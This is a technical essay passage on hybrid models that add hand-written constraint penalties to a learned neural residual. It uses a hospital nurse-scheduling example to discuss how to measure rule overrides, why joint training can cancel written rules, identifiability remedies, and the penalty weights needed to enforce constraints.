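### Counting both removals

A high agreement score can mean that the rules regularly change the outcome, or that the residual may have favoured a compliant roster anyway. We can distinguish these cases by also running the model with only the residual and checking whether the choice stays the same. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 decisions, each with at least one compliant roster available.

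| | Matches the residual-only choice | Differs from the residual-only choice |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a rules-only choice | 880 | 20 |
| Matches no rules-only choice | 70 | 30 |

This two-by-two count combines the Sidechannel Independence Score with the two ablations of a single decision. It is a proposed metric, not an established one.

In 880 decisions, the roster with the lowest residual also complied with every rule. Such a roster minimises both parts and therefore their sum, so these decisions don't show which part decides when the two conflict. In 20 decisions, the rules led the scheduler to return a compliant roster instead of the one with the lowest residual. In another 70, it returned the roster with the lowest residual even though that roster broke a rule, as it did with roster B.

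The remaining 30 decisions are compromises, in which the scheduler picks a roster that neither part would have selected alone. Suppose three rosters have penalties of 3, 1 and 0 and residuals of 0, 1 and 4. Their totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the scheduler picks the second roster. Compromises also count as overrides, because they break a rule when a compliant roster was available. This brings the number of overrides to 70 plus 30, or 10% of all decisions.

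The scheduler's choices agreed with the rules 90% of the time, but the network and the rules conflicted in only 120 decisions, and the scheduler chose a compliant roster in 20 of those. A manager who saw only the 90% would greatly overestimate how often the rules prevail in a conflict.

Agreement can also be high by chance. Imagine a model that approves or rejects requests for leave. If each part alone would approve 95% of requests, for unrelated reasons, the two will agree on about 90% of them. Debot and Marra had to deal with a similar problem in MNIST-Addition, where the 19 possible sums are separate yes-or-no outputs. Two predictions of different sums still agree on 17 of the 19 outputs, so they count a match only when the whole set is the same. (With only two possible answers there are no compromises, because when the parts disagree, the choice has to match one of them.)

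Both removals require a new minimisation, and an imperfect search can return a different roster by chance. Running the full scheduler twice with different random seeds shows how much disagreement the search alone produces. The residual-only choice can also mislead, because a network trained only with the rules in place may never have learned to avoid absurd rosters, such as one that gives every night shift to the same nurse.

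### Accuracy is a different question

Concept channel importance, another measure for models with a side channel, uses Shapley values to divide accuracy between the two channels. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right 50% of the time with neither channel, 80% with the concepts alone, 50% with the side channel alone and 76% with both. The concepts' Shapley value is 28 percentage points and the side channel's is −2. The total gain is 26 points, so the concepts get 108% of the credit.

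The shares become harder to interpret as the total gain approaches zero. If the concepts alone give 60% accuracy, the side channel alone 40% and both together 51%, the Shapley values are 10.5 and −9.5 points. They sum to a gain of 1 point, so the concepts' share is 1,050%. A share above 100% means that the other channel reduced accuracy, not that the model ignored it. The measure also requires known correct answers, which a hospital doesn't have for its rosters.

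A part's contribution share can rise while the model's performance falls. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose internal state is the sum of a part for known concepts, a part for unknown concepts and a residual that absorbs whatever those two miss. When the developers trained it without the residual, its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, and they kept the residual. The share contributed by concepts rose to 100% without it, but this was no evidence that the concepts had become better at the task, because nothing else remained in the sum.

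Most published ablations report only performance. In *JevVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an energy function to choose among actions proposed by a robot-control model that they left unchanged. The energy combines a quadratic function of the action, whose coefficients are set by a network, with a nonlinear residual from another network. A low-rank component of the quadratic term links the action's coordinates. All of these parts are learned, so the ablations compare only learned parts and include no hand-written constraint.

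On 1,800 simulated pick-and-place tasks from the CLIPort benchmark, the full version succeeded 639 times, or 35.5%. The success rate was 2.11 percentage points lower without the quadratic term, 1.33 points lower without the nonlinear residual and 0.83 points lower without the low-rank component. The version without the low-rank component also had a different training objective, so its result reflects both changes. Wang and colleagues imply that they retrained the other two versions as well. If they did, the remaining terms could have compensated for the missing one, and the drop in success rate would measure how useful a term is to the design, not how often it decides in the finished model.

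Even without retraining, the fall in success wouldn't show how many decisions changed. The 2.11 points amount to 38 tasks, so at least 38 outcomes differ between the two versions, but the number of different choices could be far larger. In the comparison with the original robot-control model, for example, the full energy function replaced the original action in 1,316 of the 1,800 cases, or 73%. This changed only 141 outcomes, turning 82 failures into successes and 59 successes into failures, for a net gain of 23 tasks, or 1.28 points.

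A version without global image features turned 70 failures into successes and 70 successes into failures, so its success rate matched the original model's even though at least 140 choices had changed. Wang and colleagues count replaced actions for the full version and for three deliberately spoiled versions, such as one trained on shuffled labels, but not for the three versions with a term removed. Their ablations therefore don't show how often each term determined the action.

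### How many decisions are enough?

For an agreement rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is valid whatever the true rate is, provided that the cases are independent draws from the same population. The chance that the observed rate in $n$ cases differs from the true rate by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 40}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

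A margin of error of 0.05 requires 738 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number, to about 2,950. Debot and Marra illustrate the inequality with a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs and give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the formula gives a margin of about plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. An interval as narrow as theirs would require about 4,600 inputs.

The same margin applies to each cell of the two-by-two count as a share of all decisions. Estimating the share of conflicts in which the scheduler complied takes more decisions, because only conflicts count towards the sample. If 12% of decisions involve a conflict, as in the invented example, it would take about 6,150 decisions to collect 738 conflicts.

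A margin of 0.05 is too wide to be useful for a rate that ought to be near zero, so rare overrides require a different calculation. If the true override rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent decisions is $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.001$, this falls below 5% at 2,995 decisions, so that many decisions without an override support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. If one override occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 decisions.

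At a thousand decisions a year, the hospital would wait three years for the clean record, so it would do better to replay old weeks or simulate new ones. Consecutive weeks on one ward also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. An override is possible only when the residual-only choice breaks a rule. If that happens in 12% of decisions, 3,000 decisions contain about 360 such conflicts, and finding no overrides among them can only bound the override rate during conflicts at about 0.8%.

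## Is the split between the parts real if they were trained together?

Every measure so far starts from a table with one column for the explicit terms and one for the learned residual. Anyone can check the explicit column, because people wrote the weights and the missing hours can be counted. The residual column, however, depends on training. If the rules were already in the energy function while the network trained, the network fitted whatever the rules did not account for, and it would have learned a different residual under different rules. So the 0.5 for roster B may reflect the manager's choice of weight as much as the roster itself.

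### One total, many splits

Let $W(x,y)$ be the sum of the explicit terms, so that $E=W+R$. Take any function $g(x,y)$, add it to the explicit part and subtract it from the residual:

$$[W(x,y)+g(x,y)]+[R(x,y)-g(x,y)]=W(x,y)+R(x,y).$$

Moving energy from one part to the other doesn't change any answer's total energy. The model therefore picks the same answer, with the same margin over every foil and the same probabilities, so we can't tell from its decisions which split it uses. A split is identifiable if the data and the training procedure determine the individual parts as well as their sum. In an additive model with an unrestricted residual, the split isn't identifiable.

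The explanations of a decision do change. Suppose $g$ adds 2 for each missing hour, which raises the rest weight from 2 to 4. B's explicit terms rise to 4, its residual falls to −1.5, and its total stays at 2.5. Against C, the margin of 1.5 now splits into −4 for the rules and +5.5 for the residual, instead of −2 and +3.5. Against A, the rules used to favour B by 1 and now oppose it by 1, so they conflict with the residual where they used to agree with it, although the scheduler behaves identically.

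Some conclusions still hold. B breaks a rule and C breaks none, so no set of non-negative weights can make the rules score B better than C, and the residual must supply at least the whole margin by which B beats C. B is therefore an override whichever of these weights are used, and only the size of the residual's contribution is arbitrary. The override rate over a thousand decisions isn't arbitrary either, because counting overrides requires only the chosen rosters, the rules and a check that a compliant roster existed.

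Removing the rules and keeping the residual is less reliable. If the rest weight is 0.25 and the residuals are 2 for A and 2.25 for B, the full scheduler still picks B, but the residual alone picks A. Re-splitting the energy can move decisions between the columns of the previous section's two-by-two count, but not between the rows.

### Training cancels what people wrote

Fixing the weights by hand determines the split arithmetically, since $W$ is then known and $R$ is the rest, but training can still undo the rule by changing $R$.

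Suppose the network trains by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting $R$ until the recorded decisions are as probable as possible under the Gibbs distribution. The average log-probability of the records is highest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, $p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$. If the residual can take any value for any answer, it can reach this optimum, where

$$-W(x,y)-R(x,y)-\log Z(x)=\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x),$$

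and therefore

$$R(x,y)=-\log p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)-W(x,y)-\log Z(x).$$

As before, $\log Z$ is a constant and doesn't affect any choice. The residual contains a negative copy of every penalty in $W$, so adding $W$ back to get the total energy cancels the penalties and leaves only $-\log p_{\text{data}}$ and that constant. On the training distribution, the finished model therefore behaves as if it had no hand-written rules.

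This holds for any loss that depends only on the total energy, not just maximum likelihood. Suppose $R$ is the best residual for the rules $W$. If the designer had written $W'$ instead, the residual $R+W-W'$ would give the same total energy and so the same loss, which makes it the best residual for $W'$.

Suppose past schedulers choosing among the rosters picked A 6% of the time, B 77% and C 17%. The table gives each roster's explicit terms and residual when the model is trained with a rest weight of 2, when it is trained with a rest weight of 4, and when the manager raises the weight from 2 to 4 after training.

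| Roster | Trained at 2 | Trained at 4 | Trained at 2, then raised to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| B | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| C | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Choice | B | B | C |

Doubling the penalty changes the choice to C only if it is done after training. If the hospital then retrains the network on the same old records with the new weight, B's residual drops to −1.5 and the scheduler chooses B again. A hospital that retrains every month could undo a deliberate policy change this way, and the configuration file would still show a weight of 4. Retraining also raises the weight at which C overtakes B, from 3.5 in the scheduler trained at a weight of 2 to 5.5 in the one trained at 4.

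At this optimum the model breaks each rule exactly as often as the people in the records did. Because it doesn't break the rules more often than they did, adding the constraints at inference can't reduce the error, according to Wang, He and colleagues' result for classifiers.

The derivation assumes an unrestricted residual, finite penalties, and enough data to determine every frequency. A hard constraint survives training because no finite residual can offset an infinite penalty. Real networks are smoother than the derivation assumes, and training usually stops before the optimum, so cancellation is probably only partial in practice.

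### How much do networks take over?

The best measurements come from regression and from hybrids of physics and neural networks. In these models the readable part predicts a quantity instead of penalising a violation, but the parts are still added together, so the same algebra applies.

Statisticians call a model semi-structured when it adds a neural network to an interpretable regression. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2021) describes the ambiguity for this class. If the network receives the same inputs as the regression, it can also learn a linear effect, and a modeller can move any amount of that effect between the two parts without changing the model's predictions.

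The smallest demonstration comes from *deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software package for such models. It uses 1,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was $2x$ plus random noise. A plain linear regression estimated the coefficient of $x$ at 2.010. When a network that also received $x$ was added, the readable coefficient was 0.907. The network presumably supplied the missing slope of about 1.1, so the predictions may not have suffered, but reading 0.907 as the effect of $x$ would understate it by more than half.

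*A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, Liew and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger application, predicting the turning forces at people's joints from body-worn sensors. The readable part is a map of how strongly a sensor reading at one moment affects the force at another, and it runs alongside a deep network designed for time series. After joint training, the readable part showed no effect for a gyroscope on the shank. Correcting the split revealed clear patterns. For example, a higher gyroscope reading early in the movement went with a lower value in the first half of one of the hip forces. Someone who had looked only at the uncorrected maps would have concluded that the gyroscope didn't matter.

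The network accounted for about half of the effect in one case and nearly all of it in the other. These fractions probably depend on training choices such as learning rates and starting values, so it would be a mistake to treat either as a property of the thing being modelled.

Engineers report the same trouble when they combine known physics with a network. *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (Koune and Cicirello, 2025) describes a model that compresses each measurement of a structure, such as a bridge, into a few hidden variables and then reconstructs the measurement from them. Some of the hidden variables feed a physical formula and others feed a network. Koune and Cicirello warn that the flexible network tends to displace the physics, citing Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), and that the physical variables then lose their meaning.

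Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, separate a theoretical identifiability problem from a practical one. One of their examples is a pendulum with friction and an external force. The hand-written part is the equation for an ideal pendulum with unknown frequency, and a network supplies the rest. They argue that the network's hidden variables are not identifiable even in theory, because a flexible network can transform them and still generate the same data. By contrast, changing the frequency changes the fit, because the written equation has a fixed form. In practice, though, the network can compensate for a wrong frequency, and training may settle on a trivial value for it.

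Their experiments also show why a good fit is no evidence of a good split. On the pendulum, an earlier hybrid that limits the network's flexibility reconstructed observed swings with a mean squared error of 0.027, slightly better than the 0.029 of Ye and colleagues' method. But when each model had to predict a swing with the same physical parameters and a different starting position, the earlier hybrid's error was 1.74, about 25 times the new method's 0.069.

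### Projecting the network's output

The most developed remedy forbids the network to contribute anything that the readable part could have contributed. Let $X$ be a table with one row per observation and one column per readable feature. The regression predicts $X\beta$, and the network predicts $U\gamma$, where $U$ holds the features in its last hidden layer and $\gamma$ their weights. The projection matrix $P_X=XX^{\dagger}$, with $X^{\dagger}$ the pseudoinverse of $X$, turns any list of predictions into the closest list that the readable features can produce. Its complement, $P_X^{\perp}=I-P_X$, keeps what is left. The corrected model is

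$$\eta=X\beta+P_X^{\perp}U\gamma.$$

Rügamer, Kolb and Klein prove that regressing the network's output on the readable features and keeping only the errors makes the linear part identifiable. In the toy case, this brought the readable coefficient back to 2.002.

They apply the projection during training, and *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) shows how that can fail. Networks usually train on small batches of data. If a batch contains fewer observations than there are readable features, the features can reproduce any output, so the projection leaves zero and the network contributes nothing. Predictions also come to depend on which other cases are in the batch, with an extra error that shrinks only in proportion to the batch size.

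His alternative trains the model without restriction and corrects the split afterwards. It replaces the network's output with $P_X^{\perp}U\gamma$ and the coefficients with

$$\tilde\beta=\beta+X^{\dagger}U\gamma.$$

The second term is the linear effect that the network had learned, now assigned to the regression. None of the predictions on the data change. Rügamer, Liew and colleagues used an extension of this procedure on the sensor data to recover the missing maps.

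The method carries over to an energy function because the explicit terms are linear in their weights. Rosters replace observations, and the violations $v_k$ replace readable features. A constant column is also needed to account for the arbitrary constant in the residual. With only rosters A, B and C, there are three energies and three columns, so the explicit terms and the constant can fit all three energies exactly, and the residual falls to zero. The constant becomes 4, the coverage weight falls from 3 to 1, and the rest weight falls from 2 to −1.5.

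A negative rest weight rewards the scheduler for taking away an hour of somebody's rest. Nobody at the hospital wrote that.

### Is the corrected split a discovery or a convention?

This result gives some support to the objection that orthogonalisation (the usual name for this projection) assigns every shared effect to the readable part rather than finding the true split. Rügamer acknowledges that his procedure moves all the linear effects it finds in the network to the regression. It would be just as consistent to assign them all to the network or divide them equally.

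In the toy case, the convention appears to discover the true coefficient because the data contained nothing but $2x$. Suppose instead that the outcome is $2x+3u$, where $u$ is visible only in a photograph and equals $0.5x$ plus independent noise. A network that reads photographs might learn $3u$ perfectly, while the regression learns $2x$. On average, $3u$ rises by 1.5 for each unit of $x$, so the projection moves 1.5 to the regression and raises its coefficient to 3.5. That coefficient is unique and reproducible, but this doesn't make it causal. It correctly describes how outcomes differ between cases with different $x$, but not what would happen if someone changed $x$ and left $u$ alone.

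The convention is still useful because it gives an auditor a lower bound on the network's contribution, which an arbitrary split doesn't. Among all splits with the same total, the projected one has the smallest mean-square residual, because projection finds the combination of readable terms closest to the network's output. The residual contains only what no setting of the readable weights could have supplied.

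For an energy, the convention needs another choice. A regression has a natural set of rows, the observed cases. An energy function also covers answers that nobody would choose, so someone must decide how much each answer counts. With weights $q(y)$ that sum to one, the projection finds the constant $c$ and the adjustments $\delta_k$ that minimise

$$\sum_y q(y)\Bigl[R(x,y)-c-\sum_k\delta_k v_k(x,y)\Bigr]^2,$$

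and then adds each $\delta_k$ to the corresponding penalty weight.

The choice of $q$ can change the sign of the rest weight. If we leave out A and the coverage rule and add a roster D that is two hours short of rest and has a residual of 5, the residuals for zero, one and two missing hours are 4, 0.5 and 5. When all three rosters count equally, the best straight line through these values rises by 0.5 per hour, so the residual penalises lost rest on average and the rest weight becomes 2.5. When each roster counts in proportion to its probability under the model, D has little effect because its total energy of 9 makes it improbable. The line then falls by 3.4 per hour, so the residual rewards lost rest among the rosters the scheduler is likely to use, and the rest weight becomes −1.4.

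For a hybrid energy function, it therefore seems better to leave the written weights unchanged and report $\delta_k$ separately, together with $q$. In regression, training estimates the readable coefficient anyway, so correcting it loses nothing. But in a scheduler, a person chose the weight of 2, and replacing it with −1.4 would present a learned preference as a rule. If the −3.4 is reported separately, the manager can see that the network more than offsets the penalty among likely rosters.

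### Penalising the residual

A designer can also add the size of the residual to the training loss. This has a clear effect in a simplified case where the data reveal the correct total energy $t$ of each answer and training minimises

$$(t-W-R)^2+\lambda R^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $R=(t-W)/(1+\lambda)$, and the total becomes

$$W+R=\frac{t+\lambda W}{1+\lambda}.$$

The written part no longer drops out, because the model's energy is now a weighted average of what the data imply and what the designer wrote, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. With $t=2.5$ for roster B and $\lambda=0.25$, a rest weight of 2 gives a total of 2.4 and a rest weight of 4 gives 2.8. Doubling the weight before training therefore raises the total by 0.4, a fifth of what the same change would add after training. The model also fits the data worse wherever the data and the rules disagree.

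This penalty is blunt, because it also shrinks parts of the residual that have nothing to do with the rules. Kon, de Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System*, use a more selective version. Their controller moves a heavy X-ray machine around a patient. A physical model predicts the motor input from the machine's mass, gravity and damping, and a network adds corrections for cable forces and friction. Let $r$ be the list of the network's outputs over the training data. Training minimises

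$$\text{squared error}+\lambda\lVert P_X r\rVert^2,$$

where $P_X$ projects onto the outputs that the physical model can produce. The network can learn cable forces without charge and pays only for imitating the physics.

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary training, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches full orthogonality. Kon and colleagues found $\lambda=0.1$ suitable for most problems. Part of their physical model isn't linear, so they compute the projection from an initial fit of the physics alone. The finished controller's tracking error was a fifth of the best physical model's, so separating the contributions didn't prevent the network from being useful. They describe the penalty as selecting one of many solutions that behave identically, and so accept that the choice is a convention.

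### Freezing the rules and starting from zero

In most hybrid energy functions, the explicit terms are already frozen because people wrote them and training doesn't change them. They were frozen in the derivation above too, and the residual still cancelled them. Freezing keeps the written numbers fixed but doesn't guarantee that they have any influence.

The starting point can still help. If the network's last layer starts with all its weights at zero, the residual is zero everywhere and the model initially follows the rules alone. Training then moves it away from the rules only as far as the data and training time allow.

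Carli, Clement and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics*, modelled how haulage firms switch to electric lorries. They first fitted a small set of readable equations to the output of an existing simulation. They then froze the equations and trained a network, with its last layer starting at zero, to correct the remaining error. The ratio of the network's contribution to that of the equations began at 0.0036 and settled at about 0.14.

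Carli and colleagues conclude that the network supplies less than 12.5% of the total magnitude. That follows from $0.14/1.14$, but this calculation assumes that both parts push in the same direction. If they push in opposite directions and partly cancel, the network's share is $0.14/0.86$, or 16%. The average also hides where the network matters. The simulation contains abrupt if-then switches that smooth equations can't reproduce, and at those points the network supplies most of the total. In a model that makes decisions, people might care most about these abrupt points.

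The equations Carli and colleagues used had also already been fitted to the same data, so training did little to push the network against them. A manager's rest rule has not been fitted this way, so wherever past rosters broke it, training pushes the network to cancel it. In a final phase, Carli and colleagues unfreeze the equations and train both parts together to improve accuracy, after which the freeze no longer fixes the split.

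### Changing what the network sees

Another approach is to restrict the network's inputs. In Koune and Cicirello's model, the network's correction receives variables for surrounding conditions, such as temperature, and for damage, but not the variables that feed the physical formula. They add adversarial training to teach the model to remove from each group of variables any information that belongs to another group. The method needs measurements of conditions and damage for training, and they evaluated it on three synthetic cases. A scheduler could similarly withhold the hours of rest from its network. But a network that receives the start and end times of shifts can calculate the rest between them, so the hospital would have to withhold those times as well, which would remove much of what makes the residual useful.

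Ye and colleagues change the data instead, using meta-learning, which trains a model across many related tasks. Each task is a group of observations from one underlying process, such as several swings of the same pendulum. The model receives a few swings as context, infers the network's likely hidden variables, and must then predict other swings from the same group. This rules out much of the rescrambling, because one set of hidden variables must fit many contexts.

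Under the theorem's assumptions, the hidden variables are identifiable up to a linear transformation if the data include enough distinct processes. The pendulum's network has three unknown factors, each described by two statistics, so the theorem requires $3\times2+1=7$ processes. In the experiment, the correlation between learned and true factors passed 0.85 at seven processes and levelled off from eight. The theorem also assumes that different values of the hidden variables never generate the same observation, and someone has to know which observations come from the same process. A hospital, for example, might group its rosters by ward. Even if these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't determine how much of an energy belongs to a rule, because it covers only the hidden variables behind the data.

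### Penalties that the data can identify

The model in *Behavior Learning (BL)* (Ma, Liang and Li, 2026) comes closest to an energy function. It scores answers with a readable objective minus penalties for broken constraints, and turns the scores into probabilities with a Gibbs distribution. It learns the constraints as well as their weights. In the standard version, the penalty for an inequality is a plain hinge, as in the models of Bach and colleagues.

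Because the hinge is flat wherever a rule is satisfied, different rules can give the same scores on the data. If every recorded roster gives at least 12 hours of rest, rules requiring 10 and 11 hours both give zero on every record, and more such data cannot distinguish them. The identifiable version replaces the hinge with softplus, $\log(1+e^{z})$, which rises everywhere, and penalises equality constraints with a square instead of an absolute value. Ma and colleagues prove that two models of this kind with the same structure and the same scores must have the same parameters, up to an equivalence class. The proof assumes that different building blocks give different functions and that none is a weighted sum of others.

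The smoother penalty also applies to compliant rosters and shrinks as they give more rest, so a recorded penalty of zero no longer marks compliance. For a rest rule of 11 hours, softplus adds 1.31 to a roster that gives 10 hours, 0.69 to one that gives exactly 11 and 0.31 to one that gives 12.

The guarantee also depends on the model having no separate neural residual. Every term has a restricted, readable form. An unrestricted network could reproduce the sum of all the other terms, which would break the assumption about weighted sums and bring back the function $g$ from the start of this section.

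### Where the written part still matters

The learned term cancels the explicit terms where there are data. For a roster that never appears in the records, $-\log p_{\text{data}}$ is infinite, and exact maximum likelihood would push its energy up without limit. Real training can't sum over $10^{20}$ rosters, so it compares the recorded ones with a limited sample of alternatives. The network extrapolates the learned energy of a roster unlike any in either group, so the explicit terms may be the only part of that roster's total energy that anyone chose.

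Simulating every atom of a protein is slow, so chemists often replace groups of atoms with single beads and train a network to predict the energy of any arrangement of the beads. The training data come from detailed simulations, in which bonds stay near their normal length and beads don't overlap. Because the data include no torn or crushed molecules, the network has to extrapolate their energy. If its estimate for such an arrangement is too low, a long simulation can drift into that arrangement and stay there.

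Developers of these coarse-grained models add a hand-written prior energy to prevent this. A typical one contains a spring for each bond, $\tfrac12 k(b-b_0)^2$, where $b$ is the bond's length and $b_0$ its normal length, and a repulsion that rises steeply as two beads get close. The network then learns the forces left after subtracting the prior's. Near the data, the network can correct any error in the springs, so their exact stiffness hardly affects the fitted total. The springs pull the molecule back when it moves far from the data. With $k=10$, stretching a bond 3 units beyond its normal length adds 45 to the energy.

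At large distances, the prior has to grow faster than the network's output can fall. A network with the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear, so its output eventually changes at most linearly, and a quadratic spring must eventually outweigh it. The spring may not outweigh it at moderate distances, where the network's output could still fall faster than the spring's energy rises. The hand-written growth terms in the model of elastic materials from the first section play a similar role at extreme deformations.

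A linear penalty on missing rest protects less well than a spring. Suppose the hospital's records contain only rosters missing zero or one hour of rest, and the scheduler has to score one missing eight. A rest weight of 2 adds 16 to the energy, and a weight of 4 adds 32. But when one hour is missing, the network trained at 4 has learned to subtract 2 more than the network trained at 2. If it subtracts the same extra 2 from any roster with missing rest, the eight-hour roster's total is 14 higher than under the scheduler trained at 2, so the manager's stricter weight has an effect. If it instead subtracts an extra 2 for each missing hour, the discount is 16, and both schedulers give the roster the same energy.

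## When does the learned term outvote an explicit constraint?

Once training has finished, the residual stops changing, and arithmetic settles whether a rule can hold. Let $y$ be an answer that violates at least one constraint and $y'$ an answer that satisfies them all. The explicit terms add nothing to $y'$, so $y$ has the lower energy exactly when

$$\sum_k w_k v_k(x,y) < R(x,y')-R(x,y).$$

The left side is the penalty on $y$, and the right side is how much less energy the residual assigns to $y$ than to the compliant answer. If any violating answer passes this test against the best compliant one, the lowest-energy answer is an override. For roster B against roster C, the penalty is 2 and the difference in residual energy is 3.5, so B passes.

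The critical weight is the penalty weight above which the learned term no longer overrides the constraint. With a rest weight of $w$, B's energy is $0.5+w$ and C's is 4, so the two rosters tie at $w=3.5$ and the scheduler picks C at any higher weight. This calculation holds everything else fixed, including the residual. Retraining can change the residual and so move the critical weight, as it did from 3.5 to 5.5 in the earlier example.

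The scheduler's choice also depends on the weights of the other rules. Suppose an uncovered slot added 1 to the energy instead of 3, so that A's energy was 3. Raising the rest weight past 2.5 would then switch the scheduler from B to A. Nobody would lose any rest, but a slot would go uncovered, and no rest weight would produce C.

With one rule and many possible answers, let $R^*$ be the lowest residual among the compliant ones. The critical weight is then the largest value of

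$$\frac{R^*-R(x,y)}{v(x,y)}$$

over all violating answers, or zero if that value is negative. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, proves this for minimisation problems in general, whether or not any part of the objective comes from training. The ratio is the residual's discount per unit of violation. A roster four hours short of rest with a residual of −2 would have a larger total advantage over C than B has, 6 instead of 3.5. But that is only 1.5 per hour, so B would still set the critical weight.

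Raising a rule's weight never increases the chosen answer's violation of that rule, and once the violation reaches zero it stays there. An engineer can therefore find the critical weight for one week by testing weights and halving the search interval each time, provided the software finds the true minimum at every step.

### A weight that rules out every override

Next week has different rosters and a different critical weight. A guarantee for all weeks needs a bound on the residual. Suppose the residuals of any two rosters for the same week differ by at most $r$, the smallest possible violation is $d$, and a fully compliant roster exists. Any violating roster then has a penalty of at least $wd$, while the residual can favour it by at most $r$. If

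$$w>\frac{r}{d},$$

no override is possible. With several rules, it is enough for each weight to exceed $r/d_k$, where $d_k$ is the smallest possible violation of rule $k$, because breaking even one rule then costs more than the residual can give back.

For the three rosters, $r$ is $4-0.5=3.5$ and $d$ is one hour, so the bound is 3.5, the same as the critical weight. The two are equal only because B has the lowest residual and C, the one compliant roster, has the highest. Usually the bound is larger than necessary.

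The bound also depends on how finely the software measures rest. If it counts quarter-hours, $d$ falls to 0.25 and the bound rises to 14 per hour. If it counts minutes, the bound is 210. The fixed penalty that Srikumar and Roth describe avoids this, because a penalty above $r$ is always enough. However, it penalizes a short breach as much as a long one, which matters in a week when no roster complies.

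Very large weights cause trouble in such weeks too. With the rest weight at 210 and the coverage weight at its own bound of 3.5, one missing hour of rest adds the same penalty as 60 uncovered slots. A manager who raised the rest weight only to prevent overrides would also have set this trade-off between rest and coverage, probably without meaning to.

### When violations can be arbitrarily small

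If a shift can end at any moment, there is no smallest violation. As $d$ shrinks towards zero, $r/d$ grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. The right comparison is then between how fast the penalty rises as an answer crosses the limit and how fast the residual falls.

Let $y$ be the number of hours a shift runs past its legal limit, so the constraint is $y\le 0$ and a negative $y$ means an early finish. Suppose the residual is $-y$, perhaps because longer shifts mean fewer handovers. With the linear penalty $w\max\{y,0\}$, an overrun has energy $(w-1)y$ and an early finish has energy $-y$, which is positive. If $w$ is above 1, the minimum is at $y=0$ and the shift ends exactly at the legal limit. If $w$ is below 1, each further hour of overrun lowers the energy, so there is no minimum.

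A squared penalty works differently. The energy of an overrun is $wy^2-y$, whose derivative is zero when $2wy=1$, so the minimum is at

$$y=\frac{1}{2w}.$$

A weight of 10 leaves an overrun of 0.05 hours (three minutes), and a weight of 1,000 leaves about two seconds. No finite weight removes the overrun completely, because at the limit the squared penalty has zero slope while the residual has a slope of −1, so going slightly past the limit always lowers the total energy.

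Optimisation researchers call a penalty exact if some finite weight makes the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. Dolgopolik credits the exact penalty method to Eremin and Zangwill, who developed it in the 1960s. He also shows that the flatness problem applies to any smooth penalty that is zero on every compliant answer. Such a penalty must have zero slope at the boundary, so it usually can't be exact unless the residual is already flat there. The plain hinge avoids this because it has a corner at the limit.

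Under the squared penalty, an auditor who counts every non-zero violation would record a breach on every shift, even though the residual can change the result very little and a three-minute violation may not matter to anyone. With squared penalties, the size of the violation is therefore more informative than the count.

The softplus penalty that Ma and colleagues use for identifiability is smooth but can still enforce the limit, because it isn't zero on compliant answers. With a residual of $-y$ and a weight $w$ above 1, the minimum is at $y=-\ln(w-1)$. A weight of 2 puts the minimum exactly on the limit, while a weight of 10 ends the shift about 2.2 hours earlier than the rule requires.

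### How steep the residual can be

For more complicated answers, the residual's Lipschitz constant $L$ replaces $r/d$. It is the most that the residual can change per unit of distance between two answers. Suppose the violation grows by at least $a$ per unit of distance from the nearest compliant answer. If a violating answer is at distance $\delta$ from that compliant answer, its residual can be lower by at most $L\delta$, while its penalty is at least $wa\delta$. A weight $w$ above $L/a$ therefore gives the compliant answer the lower total energy. For the overrunning shift, both $L$ and $a$ are 1, which gives the weight of 1 found above. If the software recorded only half of each overrun, $a$ would be 0.5 and the weight would have to double.

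Both conditions have to hold everywhere. In one of Dolgopolik's examples, the residual beyond the limit is $1-(y+1)^2$, which falls increasingly steeply. Its slope near the limit is −2, so any linear weight above 2 makes $y=0$ better than its immediate neighbours. With a weight of 10, the energy of an overrun $y$ is $8y-y^2$, which is positive up to 8 and negative beyond it. An answer that violates the constraint by 9 therefore has lower energy than the compliant answer, $y=0$. A larger weight moves the crossing point further out but doesn't remove it.

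In another of his examples, the residual and the violation measure both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet no finite weight works. The violation measure rises up to $y=1$ and then declines as $1/y$, so the worst answers look almost compliant. The minimum is at $y=16$ for a weight of 2 and at $y=400$ for a weight of 10. As the weight rises, the recorded violation necessarily falls, but the answer moves further from compliance. A hospital could create a similar problem by dividing missing rest by the total number of shifts, since adding shifts would lower the measured violation.

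The penalty weight needed to enforce a constraint can also vary from case to case. *Settling* (2026) describes an energy with a constraint term and a second term that grows with the squared distance from a learned network's proposal. The method assumes that valid configurations have lower energy than invalid ones nearby. Suppose the constraint term is a linear penalty on overruns and the second term has a weight of 1. If the network proposes an overrun of 2 hours, the penalty weight must be at least 4 to bring the answer back to the limit. If it proposes 10 hours, the weight must be at least 20, and a weight of 4 leaves an overrun of 8 hours. With a fixed weight, the assumption can therefore hold when the proposed overrun is small and fail when it is large.

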